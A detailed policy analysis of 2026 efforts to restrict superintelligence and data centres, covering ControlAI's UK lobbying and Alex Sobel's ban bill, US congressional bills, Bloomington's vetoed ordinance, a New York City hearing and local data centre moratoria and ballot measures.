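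These effects are far larger than ControlAI's experience would suggest, for several reasons. A member of New Hampshire's House represents about 3,500 people and a British MP more than 100,000, so one message counts for less at Westminster. Each experiment concerned an upcoming vote on a subject people understood, while MPs had no vote on superintelligence coming up. British parties also control their members' votes much more tightly than American state parties do. Butler and Nickerson's result suggests one cheap improvement. ControlAI shows lawmakers a national YouGov poll in which 87% of people wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, but a figure for an MP's own constituency might persuade that MP more.

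PauseAI UK also has a tool that helps people write to their MPs, and either group could use its tool to run an experiment like Bergan's. About 600 MPs had not signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. ControlAI could pick half of their constituencies at random, ask subscribers there to write, and compare the numbers of new signatures after six months. If 14 MPs signed in the constituencies where subscribers were asked to write and 4 signed in the others, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But 9 against 4 would be inconclusive, so if ControlAI's estimate is right, even an experiment on the whole House of Commons might not detect the effect.

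### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI wanted signatories to go on to speak and act in Parliament, and some did. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the second, on a possible international moratorium, by thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026), which is good evidence that the campaign helped him.

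But ControlAI did not create all of this interest. In the earlier debate, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international prohibition. He said he had first read a book on the subject and spoken about it in the House in his twenties, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). The MP who opened a Commons debate the month before had thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for helping him prepare, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025).

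On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the amendment and that more than ten MPs from several parties backed it. The Commons had not considered it by early May. That summer, Sobel asked the Lords to take it up in the autumn, and on 1 December ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the cyber security bill as "upcoming".

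On 8 September, Sobel introduced a separate bill that would ban superintelligence outright. ControlAI drew it up, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping on the text. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher (an MP with no post in the government or the opposition's leadership) to make a short speech in favour of a new law. Few bills introduced this way get any further. The government said the same day that it would not support the bill, though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

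Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The letter is a stronger commitment than the earlier statement because its signatories endorsed a specific ban that the government had already rejected. Burnham has not adopted the ban, though in late November he proposed an international agreement on keeping AI under human control.

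The bill was due to have its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 bills from individual members for that day, but Sobel's is not among them. ControlAI's campaign has therefore reached level 3 (a formal proposal) on the five-level scale. It has produced no binding rule, and no AI company has changed its conduct because of it.

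ControlAI wrote the text of the bill, but it is hard to tell how much ControlAI did to create the support. By September, AI company leaders were calling for a slower pace, so some of the 70 might have been willing to sign such a letter anyway. Without ControlAI, though, there might have been no bill for them to support.

### A ban that is hard to define

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft that may differ from the text Sobel introduced, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition describes the danger that worries ControlAI better than a comparison with human intelligence would. But nobody could safely test whether a system meets it, and a company could always deny that its unfinished model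 would meet it.

ControlAI proposes regulating what it calls precursors, the things a developer would need or would achieve on the way to superintelligence. The government would have to monitor the supply of computing power for AI. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering their training data, so that their systems did not get much better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. This would apply only to skills the AI could use without meaningful human direction. Letting an AI run AI research largely by itself would be a crime unless a person approved its goals and methods before each main stage.

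These rules would affect ordinary companies much more than the ban would. Hacking ability tends to improve as models get better at programming. According to ITPro, the government's AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI systems can complete on their own was doubling in under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. The draft's list of dangerous technologies includes vehicles that can cause physical harm, so a developer might have to stop its AI from becoming good at designing cars.

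Under the bill, an individual who recklessly risks developing superintelligence could go to prison for life, as could someone who unlawfully hands AI research over to an AI. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. With penalties this severe, a vague definition could deter useful research that the law was not meant to stop.

Supporters of the bill can reply that many safety laws leave details to regulators, and that the draft requires ministers to publish their evidence for each precaution. They would find it harder to explain how the bill would affect a company that trains its models abroad. A British ban would not stop an American or Chinese company, which is why the draft also requires the government to make progress towards an international agreement.

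### Backbenchers and ministers

A majority of the House of Commons can pass a law, but the government decides how the House spends most of its time, and AI companies concentrate on the government. Using official disclosures, lgonza and the co-author counted 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined.

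This is not a fair comparison of influence, as the authors admit. Ministers have to meet companies about investment and public contracts as well as risk, and MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can count how many backbenchers the industry has lobbied. The figures still explain how a campaign can win over 7% of MPs in 16 months without changing what the government proposes. García Martínez's method is to look for lawmakers who have the time and freedom to listen, and ministers usually have less of both. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but backbenchers and peers have taken most of the action that followed.

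Parliament also hears from people who think all this is premature. In February 2026 a peer with ties to small AI businesses told the Lords that most experts expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and urged the government to help British companies win contracts now (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026). Experts' forecasts vary far more than he suggested, but many MPs probably share his priorities.

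### Canada, Congress and a group that closed

ControlAI has taken the same approach abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Andrea says this work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. ControlAI's staff testified there alongside people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period, with the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee.

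The Center for AI Policy, a small non-profit in Washington, had already tried something similar. From 2023 it lobbied Congress, and it wrote a model bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI systems to obtain permits. It ran out of money and closed in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that donors worried about AI would rather fund research than advocacy. This kind of lobbying is fragile because a few donors can end it, whatever legislators think of the case. ControlAI also relies on donations, and Andrea's report on its results ends by inviting donors to get in touch, so it has a reason to present those results favourably. Critics can also fairly object that salaried staff funded by donors are not a popular movement.

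A stronger bill than the Center's reached Congress a year after the Center closed. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced its companion, H.R. 10538, the next day. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which would halt work on any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the department had enough staff and had issued safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Someone who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

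There seems to be no public evidence that ControlAI's staff influenced either American bill. Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI in February, and calls for a slowdown were already common when he introduced the Senate bill.

Neither bill had left committee when The Standard described them, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, but in a friendlier Congress. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who helped introduce the House bill, wants the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda from the first day. But the Democrats will have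 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, who opposes mandatory licensing of AI models, could also veto anything that passes.

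## Bloomington, Indiana: a city votes to ban superintelligence

Bloomington is a university city of about 80,000 people. On 4 November 2026, its nine-member council voted 7–0, with two members absent, for a local law against superintelligence. Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it on 19 November. Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the law, conceded that the city could not yet enforce it. He hoped that if enough cities passed similar laws, state and national lawmakers would have to act.

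### A resolution fails in 2023 and passes in 2026

Rollo first raised the subject in the summer of 2023, when he proposed a resolution calling for a moratorium on general AI until developers could guarantee that it served human well-being. The resolution would not have changed any local rules. The city clerk would only have sent copies to state and national leaders. According to B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn after Indiana University weighs in*, council members received Indiana University's objection about six hours before the meeting. The university was concerned about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding IU receives". One member, Steve Volan, doubted that the state would take notice of a resolution its own flagship university opposed. After an hour's debate, Rollo saw that he lacked the votes and withdrew the resolution.

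On 10 June 2026 he tried again, and the council adopted his new resolution by nine votes to none (Bloomington Common Council, *Regular Session Memorandum*, 2026). Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges Congress to halt the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches and then surpasses people in every mental domain, unless someone can guarantee that it poses no risk of extinction. It also urges Congress to work for international agreements, and calls on other local governments to join Bloomington in raising awareness. The mayor signed it. *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a report by the local radio station WBIW, describes the resolution as directing city officials to analyse the risks, but the resolution gave a task only to the clerk, who again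 had to post the copies.

It is hard to say why the second attempt succeeded, because much had changed in three years. Volan and three other members who spoke in the 2023 debate had left the council. Its new president, Isak Asare, had helped write an AI strategy for Stockton, California. Rollo had contacted the university's computing school, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards*. The resolution also cited a press report, published five days before the vote, that Anthropic had called for a global pause.

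There is little sign that organised residents were the reason the vote passed. Indiana Public Media mentions a few citizens who spoke at the meeting, including one who thought AI was already "eliminating democracy in this country". The case is better evidence of what one persistent council member can do when the news supports his argument.

### What the ordinance would have banned

In October Rollo introduced Ordinance 2026-29. Peter Jensen, president of the Safe AI Forever Institute, a campaign group, published the ordinance's main clause in a post reproduced by RedState (2026), a conservative opinion site that opposed the ban. The clause would have prohibited any person or company from distributing superintelligence or deploying it "into the premises of any citizen or business in our City". A company with no servers in Indiana could therefore have broken the law by letting someone in Bloomington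 use its superintelligent product.

The clause does not mention building superintelligence, though Rollo's main fear is about how it would be built. He said in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* that AI systems would soon do essentially all the work of training new ones, and that superintelligence would appear then. If he is right, the danger would begin in a company's data centre, probably in another state, before anyone offered the system to a customer in Bloomington.

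The ordinance defines superintelligence as technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" on measures of intelligence and of improving itself without human help. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the federal bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, sets a much lower threshold. It covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model could therefore fall under the federal ban years before it fell under Bloomington's.

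The city could seek civil penalties (up to $2,500 a day for a continuing violation, according to RedState) or refer a case to the county prosecutor. Rollo assured his colleagues in a memo that the ordinance would create no financial liability, because it gave the city "complete enforcement discretion". That assurance depended on the city being free never to enforce the ban.

The ban could lapse if Indiana passed a suitable law of its own. Otherwise, Rollo's draft made it very hard to repeal. Scientists would first have to agree with 99.9999% certainty that the technology was safe, leaving a one-in-a-million chance of error. Then more than 95% of the city's voters would have to agree, so in an election with 60% turnout, repeal would fail even if everyone who voted supported it. These conditions look like an attempt to put numbers on the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which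 the June resolution cites. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

News reports conflict on whether the final version kept the 95% requirement. Indiana Public Media reports that the council removed it before the vote, along with possible fines for people who merely used a banned system. RedState describes it as part of what passed. Indiana Public Media is more likely to be right, since it covers the council regularly and describes the change as an amendment, while RedState's account matches the original draft. The two reports are compatible on fines, because RedState's example of an offender is a company. Rollo also confirmed the change to the fines, saying, "We're not going after the users."

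### The vote and the veto

The amended ordinance passed the day after the national elections. Two days later Jensen announced "the first law in history to ban Superintelligence" and urged other cities to copy it. He thanked expert witnesses, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. But the mayor still had to decide whether to sign the ordinance.

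Thomson accepted that AI carries risks but said that "passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle", according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*. She asked how the city would identify violations, what authority it had over them, and what enforcement would involve. She had signed a resolution about the same danger in June, so she objected more to the legal form than to the concern behind it.

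The council can override a veto with six votes, and the ban had received seven, but an override was not certain. In June the council had voted 5 to 4 to close a central street, Kirkwood Avenue, to cars for part of each year. Thomson vetoed that as well, and the attempt to override her failed on a 4 to 4 vote, according to Indiana Public Media's *City council fails to override mayor’s veto of Kirkwood Avenue closure* (2026). Rollo had voted for the closure in June but spoke against it in July.

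There seems to be no report of an override vote on the superintelligence ban. Thomson said that Rollo was open to revising it and that she wanted to keep working on "clear, enforceable safeguards", so the two may have preferred writing a new draft to fighting over the veto. On the five-level scale, the veto left the ordinance at level 3, a formal proposal.

### Why critics thought it could not work

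The hardest problem is detecting violations. A police officer who saw an AI application open on an office computer could not tell whether the model behind it was superintelligent, and the city had no obvious way to obtain the model from a company in another state. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University who specialises in cybersecurity, compared the ban to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong", since nobody would know where the line was. According to Indiana Public Media, Cate is also among the experts who think AI has already crossed the threshold Rollo wants to avoid. If so, the ban might have applied immediately to products that people in Bloomington use every day, although Rollo thought it did not yet apply to anything.

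The city's legal authority was also doubtful. Rollo argued that Bloomington could set its own rules because neither Indiana nor Congress had any on AGI, but the absence of a state law does not guarantee that a city may pass its own. Bloom Magazine's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do* explains that the legislature stops the city from setting a minimum wage or using zoning rules to require affordable housing, and once used a late addition to the state budget to cancel the city's plan to annex neighbouring land. RedState adds that under Indiana's Home Rule Act, which gives cities their general powers, Bloomington could not hold the repeal election in Rollo's draft unless the legislature expressly allowed it.

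Thomson found the threat to privacy "especially troubling". To catch a banned system, the city might have to monitor what people did on their own computers. Five weeks before her veto, the council had voted to ban automated licence plate readers because it did not trust other government agencies with the footage. Rollo could answer that the amended ordinance targeted companies and that the city need not monitor anyone. But without monitoring, the city would probably learn of a violation only if a company admitted it or an insider came forward.

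Cate said that everyone he sent the news to "laughed out loud", and some people online called the vote political theatre. Others feared it would leave the city and its university behind. Cate did not dispute that AI poses serious risks or that governments should regulate it. He thought the council should start with things it could control, such as a privacy ombudsman, rules for road cameras, and policies to guide police and the officials who buy digital technology.

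### A quilt of hundreds of cities

Rollo responded to most of this by saying that enforcement had never been the purpose. He told Indiana Public Media that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would make no difference. He asked people to imagine "a quilt work of hundreds of cities" with the same prohibition, which he said would make higher levels of government take the subject seriously.

The fine would indeed be trivial. At $912,500 a year, it is less than a thousandth of the billion dollars that ChatGPT's subscribers pay in a month, by the figures that Tristan Harris and Nate Hagens used. If 300 cities each collected it, the total would be about $274 million a year, or a little over 2% of that subscription income. A company would notice that, but the trouble of obeying 300 laws with slightly different definitions would probably matter more to it. Companies could respond by asking Congress for one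 national rule, probably a weak one that also overrode the city laws.

Rollo also thought that local bans could help individuals sue AI companies and obtain injunctions, which are court orders to stop an activity. This is a stronger point than the one about fines, because a judge can make a company hand over documents that a police officer would never see. The plaintiff would still have to prove that a product met the definition of superintelligence.

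The best precedent for the quilt is the nuclear freeze, which hundreds of city councils endorsed within three years of the first town votes. Those councils asked Washington to act rather than trying to ban missiles themselves. The freeze also spread because activists took the same text from place to place. Bloomington's June resolution was much closer to that model than the ordinance was, and there was no risk of a court striking it down. The ordinance brought national attention because the city claimed to have banned superintelligence, but much of that attention was mockery, which might discourage other councils from trying.

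So far there is no evidence that the theory is working. Indiana Public Media's reports of the vote and the veto name no second city with a similar ban and no state or federal lawmaker who cited Bloomington. Two weeks is too short for another council to draft and pass a law, so the lack of a second ban is weak evidence about the ordinance's influence. But the June resolution had already called on other local governments to join in, and in November, five months later, Indiana Public Media still described a local ban on AGI as new.

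The ordinance came too late to have prompted Sanders's proposed federal ban. Sanders announced the ban on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), a month before Rollo introduced the ordinance, and he had already called for a pause. Bloomington's June resolution came before the announcement, but the clerk had to send it to the president and Indiana's members of Congress, and Sanders represents Vermont. National politics more likely influenced Bloomington than the reverse, since Rollo cited the absence of state and federal law as his reason for acting.

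### New York questions the companies

The New York City Council held a hearing on AI on 5 October, a month before Bloomington's vote. Recently departed employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at those companies. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then testified that they were focused on safety and that their products already improved people's lives, according to Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council as Local Governments Take Up Safety Concerns* (2026).

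Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI declined, saying that a 1% chance of catastrophe was no more acceptable than 20%. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer also said that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Outsiders can hold the company to that standard, which is arguably more useful than a percentage, though Dwyer did not say who would judge whether the case was strong enough.

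New York's council did not need authority over the companies to ask these questions in public, but it had advantages that few cities share. New York has roughly a hundred times as many residents as Bloomington, and a company would find it awkward to skip a hearing there but has much less reason to send anyone to one in a small city.

New York's council was also considering several measures, which *Associated Press* describes only briefly. One would make companies disclose information about their AI tools. Another would require a third party to approve AI systems in the city. A third would give whistleblowers part of any fine an AI company paid for breaking the law.

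Two of these measures would reduce the detection problem that defeated Bloomington's ordinance. An official cannot tell by looking at a program whether it is superintelligent, but can ask to see proof of approval. A company's employees know things about its models that no inspector in New York could find out alone. The approval rule may still exceed the city's powers if it covers every AI system that New Yorkers use, because most of those systems run elsewhere. The Associated Press notes that even governors have limited power over a technology that crosses state lines. The rule would more likely be within the city's powers if it covered only the systems that the city buys or uses.

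### What a city can decide for itself

Bloomington had already shown what a city can do as a customer. In January 2026 residents protested against the city's licence plate cameras, supplied by the company Flock, because they feared federal agents would use the data for immigration enforcement. In March the council unanimously demanded a report on the contracts. In April Thomson announced that the city had not renewed its Flock contract, and 11 cameras came down. On 14 October the council voted unanimously to ban licence plate readers and any surveillance cameras whose footage third parties could see, according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026).

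This campaign changed the city's conduct within four months, before the council had passed any law. The county cancelled its own Flock contract in July. Rollo had hoped for this kind of imitation, although the county may have been responding to the same residents rather than copying the city. The city's decision had a downside, since local police say the cameras helped them solve murders and rapes. The city also had no authority over the university's police and the state police, who kept their own readers.

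A city could treat AI in the same way. At the 2023 meeting a Bloomington resident, Peter Dorfman, suggested that the city promise never to use algorithms trained on discriminatory data for hiring or financial decisions. To address larger dangers, a city might refuse to buy software built on a powerful AI model unless independent experts have tested the model and published their findings. City staff could check this by reading a report, without monitoring anyone's computer. If hundreds of cities wrote the same clause into their contracts, companies would have a commercial reason to comply. That reason might be weak, because cities probably account for a small share of AI companies' sales. A city that kept to its rule might also have to do without useful tools.

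Such a clause would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and no city has that power. Cities can deny permits for data centres, but companies can build them elsewhere. A council can question the companies about the danger that worries Rollo most, as New York did, or ask the national government to act on it. In June, Bloomington had made such a request, with the votes of all nine council members and the mayor's signature.

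## Local campaigns against data centres: Seattle and the 2026 ballot measures

Bloomington would have struggled to enforce its ban because officials cannot tell from outside how capable an AI system is. Data centres are much easier to regulate because they are large buildings that need land, permits and a steady supply of electricity, and companies cannot easily hide them. More than 300 American cities, towns and counties have banned or paused data centre construction, and on 3 November 2026 voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Few of these voters were trying to prevent a catastrophe, so the limits may do little to reduce the risk from frontier AI.

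### What a town can refuse

Local councils usually write the zoning rules that determine what an owner may build on a piece of land. In February 2026, residents of New Brunswick, New Jersey, stopped a small data centre less than two weeks after hearing of it. More than 300 people came to a meeting in a room built for 80, and the council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the site's permitted uses, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

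Residents can also challenge in court how a council reached its decision. Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned land beside a Civil War battlefield for 37 data centres after a 27-hour public meeting in December 2023. A homeowners' association and a battlefield trust sued. In April 2026 the state's Court of Appeals ruled that the county had not given adequate notice of the vote, and by July both developers had dropped their plans (Broadband Breakfast, *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus*, 2026).

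States often make the decisions about electricity and tax breaks, but voters can influence them too. Developers in Seattle need power from Seattle City Light, a utility that the city owns and oversees. Washington state has exempted data centres in most counties from sales tax on servers since 2010, and extended the exemption to its three most urban counties in 2022. Operators in those three counties saved $42.4 million in three years, according to KNKX's *More regulation, end tax breaks* (2026).

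These powers work best before a project is approved, because state law often protects approved projects from rules a town adopts later, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains to developers.

### Seattle's one-year moratorium

On 10 April 2026, news broke that four companies had approached City Light about building five large data centres. The centres could together have drawn 369 megawatts, about a third of what Seattle uses on an average day. The city's 30 existing data centres are relatively small. City Light said the extra demand would make it harder to supply existing residents, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash*.

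Local campaigners were already organised, because the Seattle branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, the climate group 350 Seattle and the group Troublemakers had held a series of People's Forums on AI over the previous autumn and winter. A network called Washington AI Resistance grew out of the forums. Most of the state bills it supported early in 2026 failed, but it still had its partners and mailing lists in April, according to Common Dreams.

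The council and the mayor, Katie Wilson, received more than 98,000 letters calling for a pause. More than 50 organisations, including the Seattle Education Association, signed a joint letter. The Center Square's *Seattle enacts one-year ban on data centers* describes the 98,000 as separate residents. That would be roughly one in eight people in Seattle, so the figure is more likely a count of messages, including some from people who wrote more than once or lived elsewhere. Two of the four companies dropped their plans while the letters were arriving.

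On 9 June the council voted 9–0 for a one-year moratorium on new or expanded data centres that need more than 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts, or the demand of 16,000 homes). The council can extend it by six months, and a separate resolution ordered a study of the effects on electricity, water, jobs and health. Eddie Lin, who sponsored the moratorium, told KIRO 7 that Seattle's zoning rules did not define data centres, so the city needed time to write rules for them (KIRO 7's *Seattle passes one-year data center moratorium*). Fifty-two people spoke for the moratorium and none against.

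The council might have acted without the letters. Lin said the news of the proposals had spurred him, and his colleague Debora Juarez had been working on a bill before the news broke. The Center Square reports that Wilson first called for a pause in March, before then, but The Spokesman-Review reports that her support came after the news. The letters may still explain why no council member voted against the moratorium and why no company defended data centres in public. It is also unclear why the two companies withdrew, since City Light's warning alone could have deterred them.

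House Bill 2515, which would have regulated data centres, failed in Washington's state legislature the same year after heavy lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026). Juarez said that only one of the nine state bills her office had followed on AI and data centres had passed. Activists lost in the legislature but won in Seattle with much the same allies, which suggests that industry lobbying matters less where council members see their voters in person.

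### When a moratorium runs out

The Seattle moratorium is a binding rule in force, level 4 on the five-level scale, but it expires in June 2027 unless the council extends it. The council held a public hearing in July, and there seem to be no reports of permanent rules yet. Moratoria have kept spreading within the state. Ford (2026), in *Is the honeymoon over for data centers in Washington?*, lists them in Spokane, Pasco, Federal Way, Burien and six counties. Skagit County acted before Seattle, and Burien was still considering a moratorium when Seattle voted.

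On 30 November Governor Bob Ferguson promised to seek the country's most comprehensive regulations on data centres and to end the state's remaining tax breaks for them, worth about $25 million a year. He did not call for a moratorium. More than 100 organisations want one, and according to Sundberg they want it to last three years. Representative Beth Doglio, who sponsored the failed bill and will reintroduce an expanded version, calls a moratorium "a short-term solution" and prefers lasting rules.

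Minneapolis also had a moratorium, but its council failed to put rules in place to follow it. In November the council passed rules that would have limited data centres to downtown and required it to approve each one. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them, saying that late changes had turned them into "a de facto ban" and that the city needed a strong commercial tax base to pay for its social programmes, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination*. On 20 November, the day before the moratorium was due to end, the council voted 7–5 in favour of overriding him, two votes short of the nine it needed. "Right now as we stand, there is no regulation on data centers," the council's vice president said, as CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes* (2026) reported.

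A pause passes easily partly because it postpones the hard choices. Permanent rules force a city to decide how many data centres it wants and where, and a mayor who would accept a year's study may reject its conclusions. Seattle's campaigners have their mayor's support, but they will face the same choices next summer.

### Counting the blocked projects

Several organisations track opposition to data centres across the United States, but they count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that opponents blocked or delayed, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) includes only projects that developers cancelled after sustained opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations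 double* (2026) says the research firm Relae reported only 16 cancellations for the third quarter.

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Projects included | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in Tom's Hardware | April to June | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Heatmap News | January to September | Cancelled after opposition | $260 billion |
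| Heatmap News, same count | July to September | Cancelled after opposition | $130 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July to September | 16 stopped | $64 billion |

Heatmap's tracker is probably the best guide to the total. It excludes delays and is based on continuous checks of public records, regulatory filings and local news. Its dollar figure is probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their size. But protests may not have caused all the cancellations it counts, and its figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Relae's smaller list is better evidence of cause, because local governments formally denied seven of its 16 projects and stopped another four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

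### Forty-one ballot measures

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local data centre measures and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*, published by the election reference site Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures against data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, which rejected a proposal for stricter reviews. Early news reports gave about 45 measures, with some 33 restrictive ones passing. The 33 came from an incomplete count, which The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported as "at least 33" out of 41.

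Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerates when it reports that in all the other contests voters either banned data centres or halted every planned one. Bonatesta counts five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria among the 40 results, so only half banned or paused anything. Nine were advisory. Two others require a public vote on certain large projects, and one in Perry, Ohio, requires developers who seek certain tax incentives to give financial guarantees. In many places the limit applies only to data centres above a set power demand, typically 25 megawatts.

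The results are still impressive. Residents, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures, and 77% of voters sided against data centres overall. Capital B quotes an estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The estimate comes from a group that opposes data centres, so it may be too high. Some commentators accuse national environmental funders of paying for supposedly local groups. Outside money could help a group organise, but it would hardly explain winning 40 of 41 contests.

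### Does blocking a site slow AI?

Companies need computing power to train frontier models, so fewer data centres could mean slower progress. But *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the United States may add more than 50 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, with construction of nearly half already well advanced. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium. That order has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt, or about 2% of the 2027 total, while Seattle's five proposed data centres together came to 0.7% of it.

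The $260 billion of cancelled projects in Heatmap's count is about a third of the $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend in 2026, but developers would have spread that $260 billion over several years. It is less than 3% of the $10 trillion that Davis and Olson give for the whole buildout. Davis and Olson wrote before the election, though, and half of the cancellations came in the last three months of Heatmap's count, so the share may grow.

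A small shortfall in computing capacity would not delay AI by much. Suppose a company's capacity doubles every year and local opposition leaves it 2% short of its plan. It would reach any given level of capacity about 11 days late, which is how long it takes to grow by 2%. A 10% shortfall would delay it by less than two months, and a 50% shortfall by a year. The company could also serve fewer customers to keep training its next model.

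These figures are based on the assumption that the blocked capacity is never built, but developers can build elsewhere. Kump (2026) argues in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* that data centres go wherever people are unable to refuse them. Nobody seems to have tracked a large set of cancelled projects to find out. Building abroad is not always easier. Opponents have disrupted about $42 billion of data centre investment in Europe, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. National Law Review expects owners of existing data centres to face less competition and command higher rents if local limits make sites scarce.

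Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier, who oppose a national moratorium, write in *The problem with pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI," but they deny that a pause would buy time for safety. They are right that a zoning rule doesn't make companies use the delay for safety research. A national moratorium could be different if the government used the time to pass rules. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March would halt construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, which would give companies a reason to want that legislation.

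### The case for building

In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres produced about $1.2 billion in property tax in the 2026 fiscal year, or 39% of the county's budget, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which credits Fortune for the figures. Such revenue can let a county keep other taxes lower or spend more on schools. Neighbouring Prince William County gave up an estimated $336 million over 15 years when a plan for 37 data centres fell through. That is about $22 million a year, compared with the nearly $300 million it collected from data centres in 2024. More than a hundred landowners there had agreed to sell, and many wanted the project to go ahead.

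The argument that data centres create jobs is weaker. Developers promised several thousand jobs in Prince William, but construction work ends when the building opens, and people dispute how many permanent jobs remain. Data centres also support services that residents rely on, such as hospitals and emergency calls, so Seattle set its threshold above the size of most existing ones.

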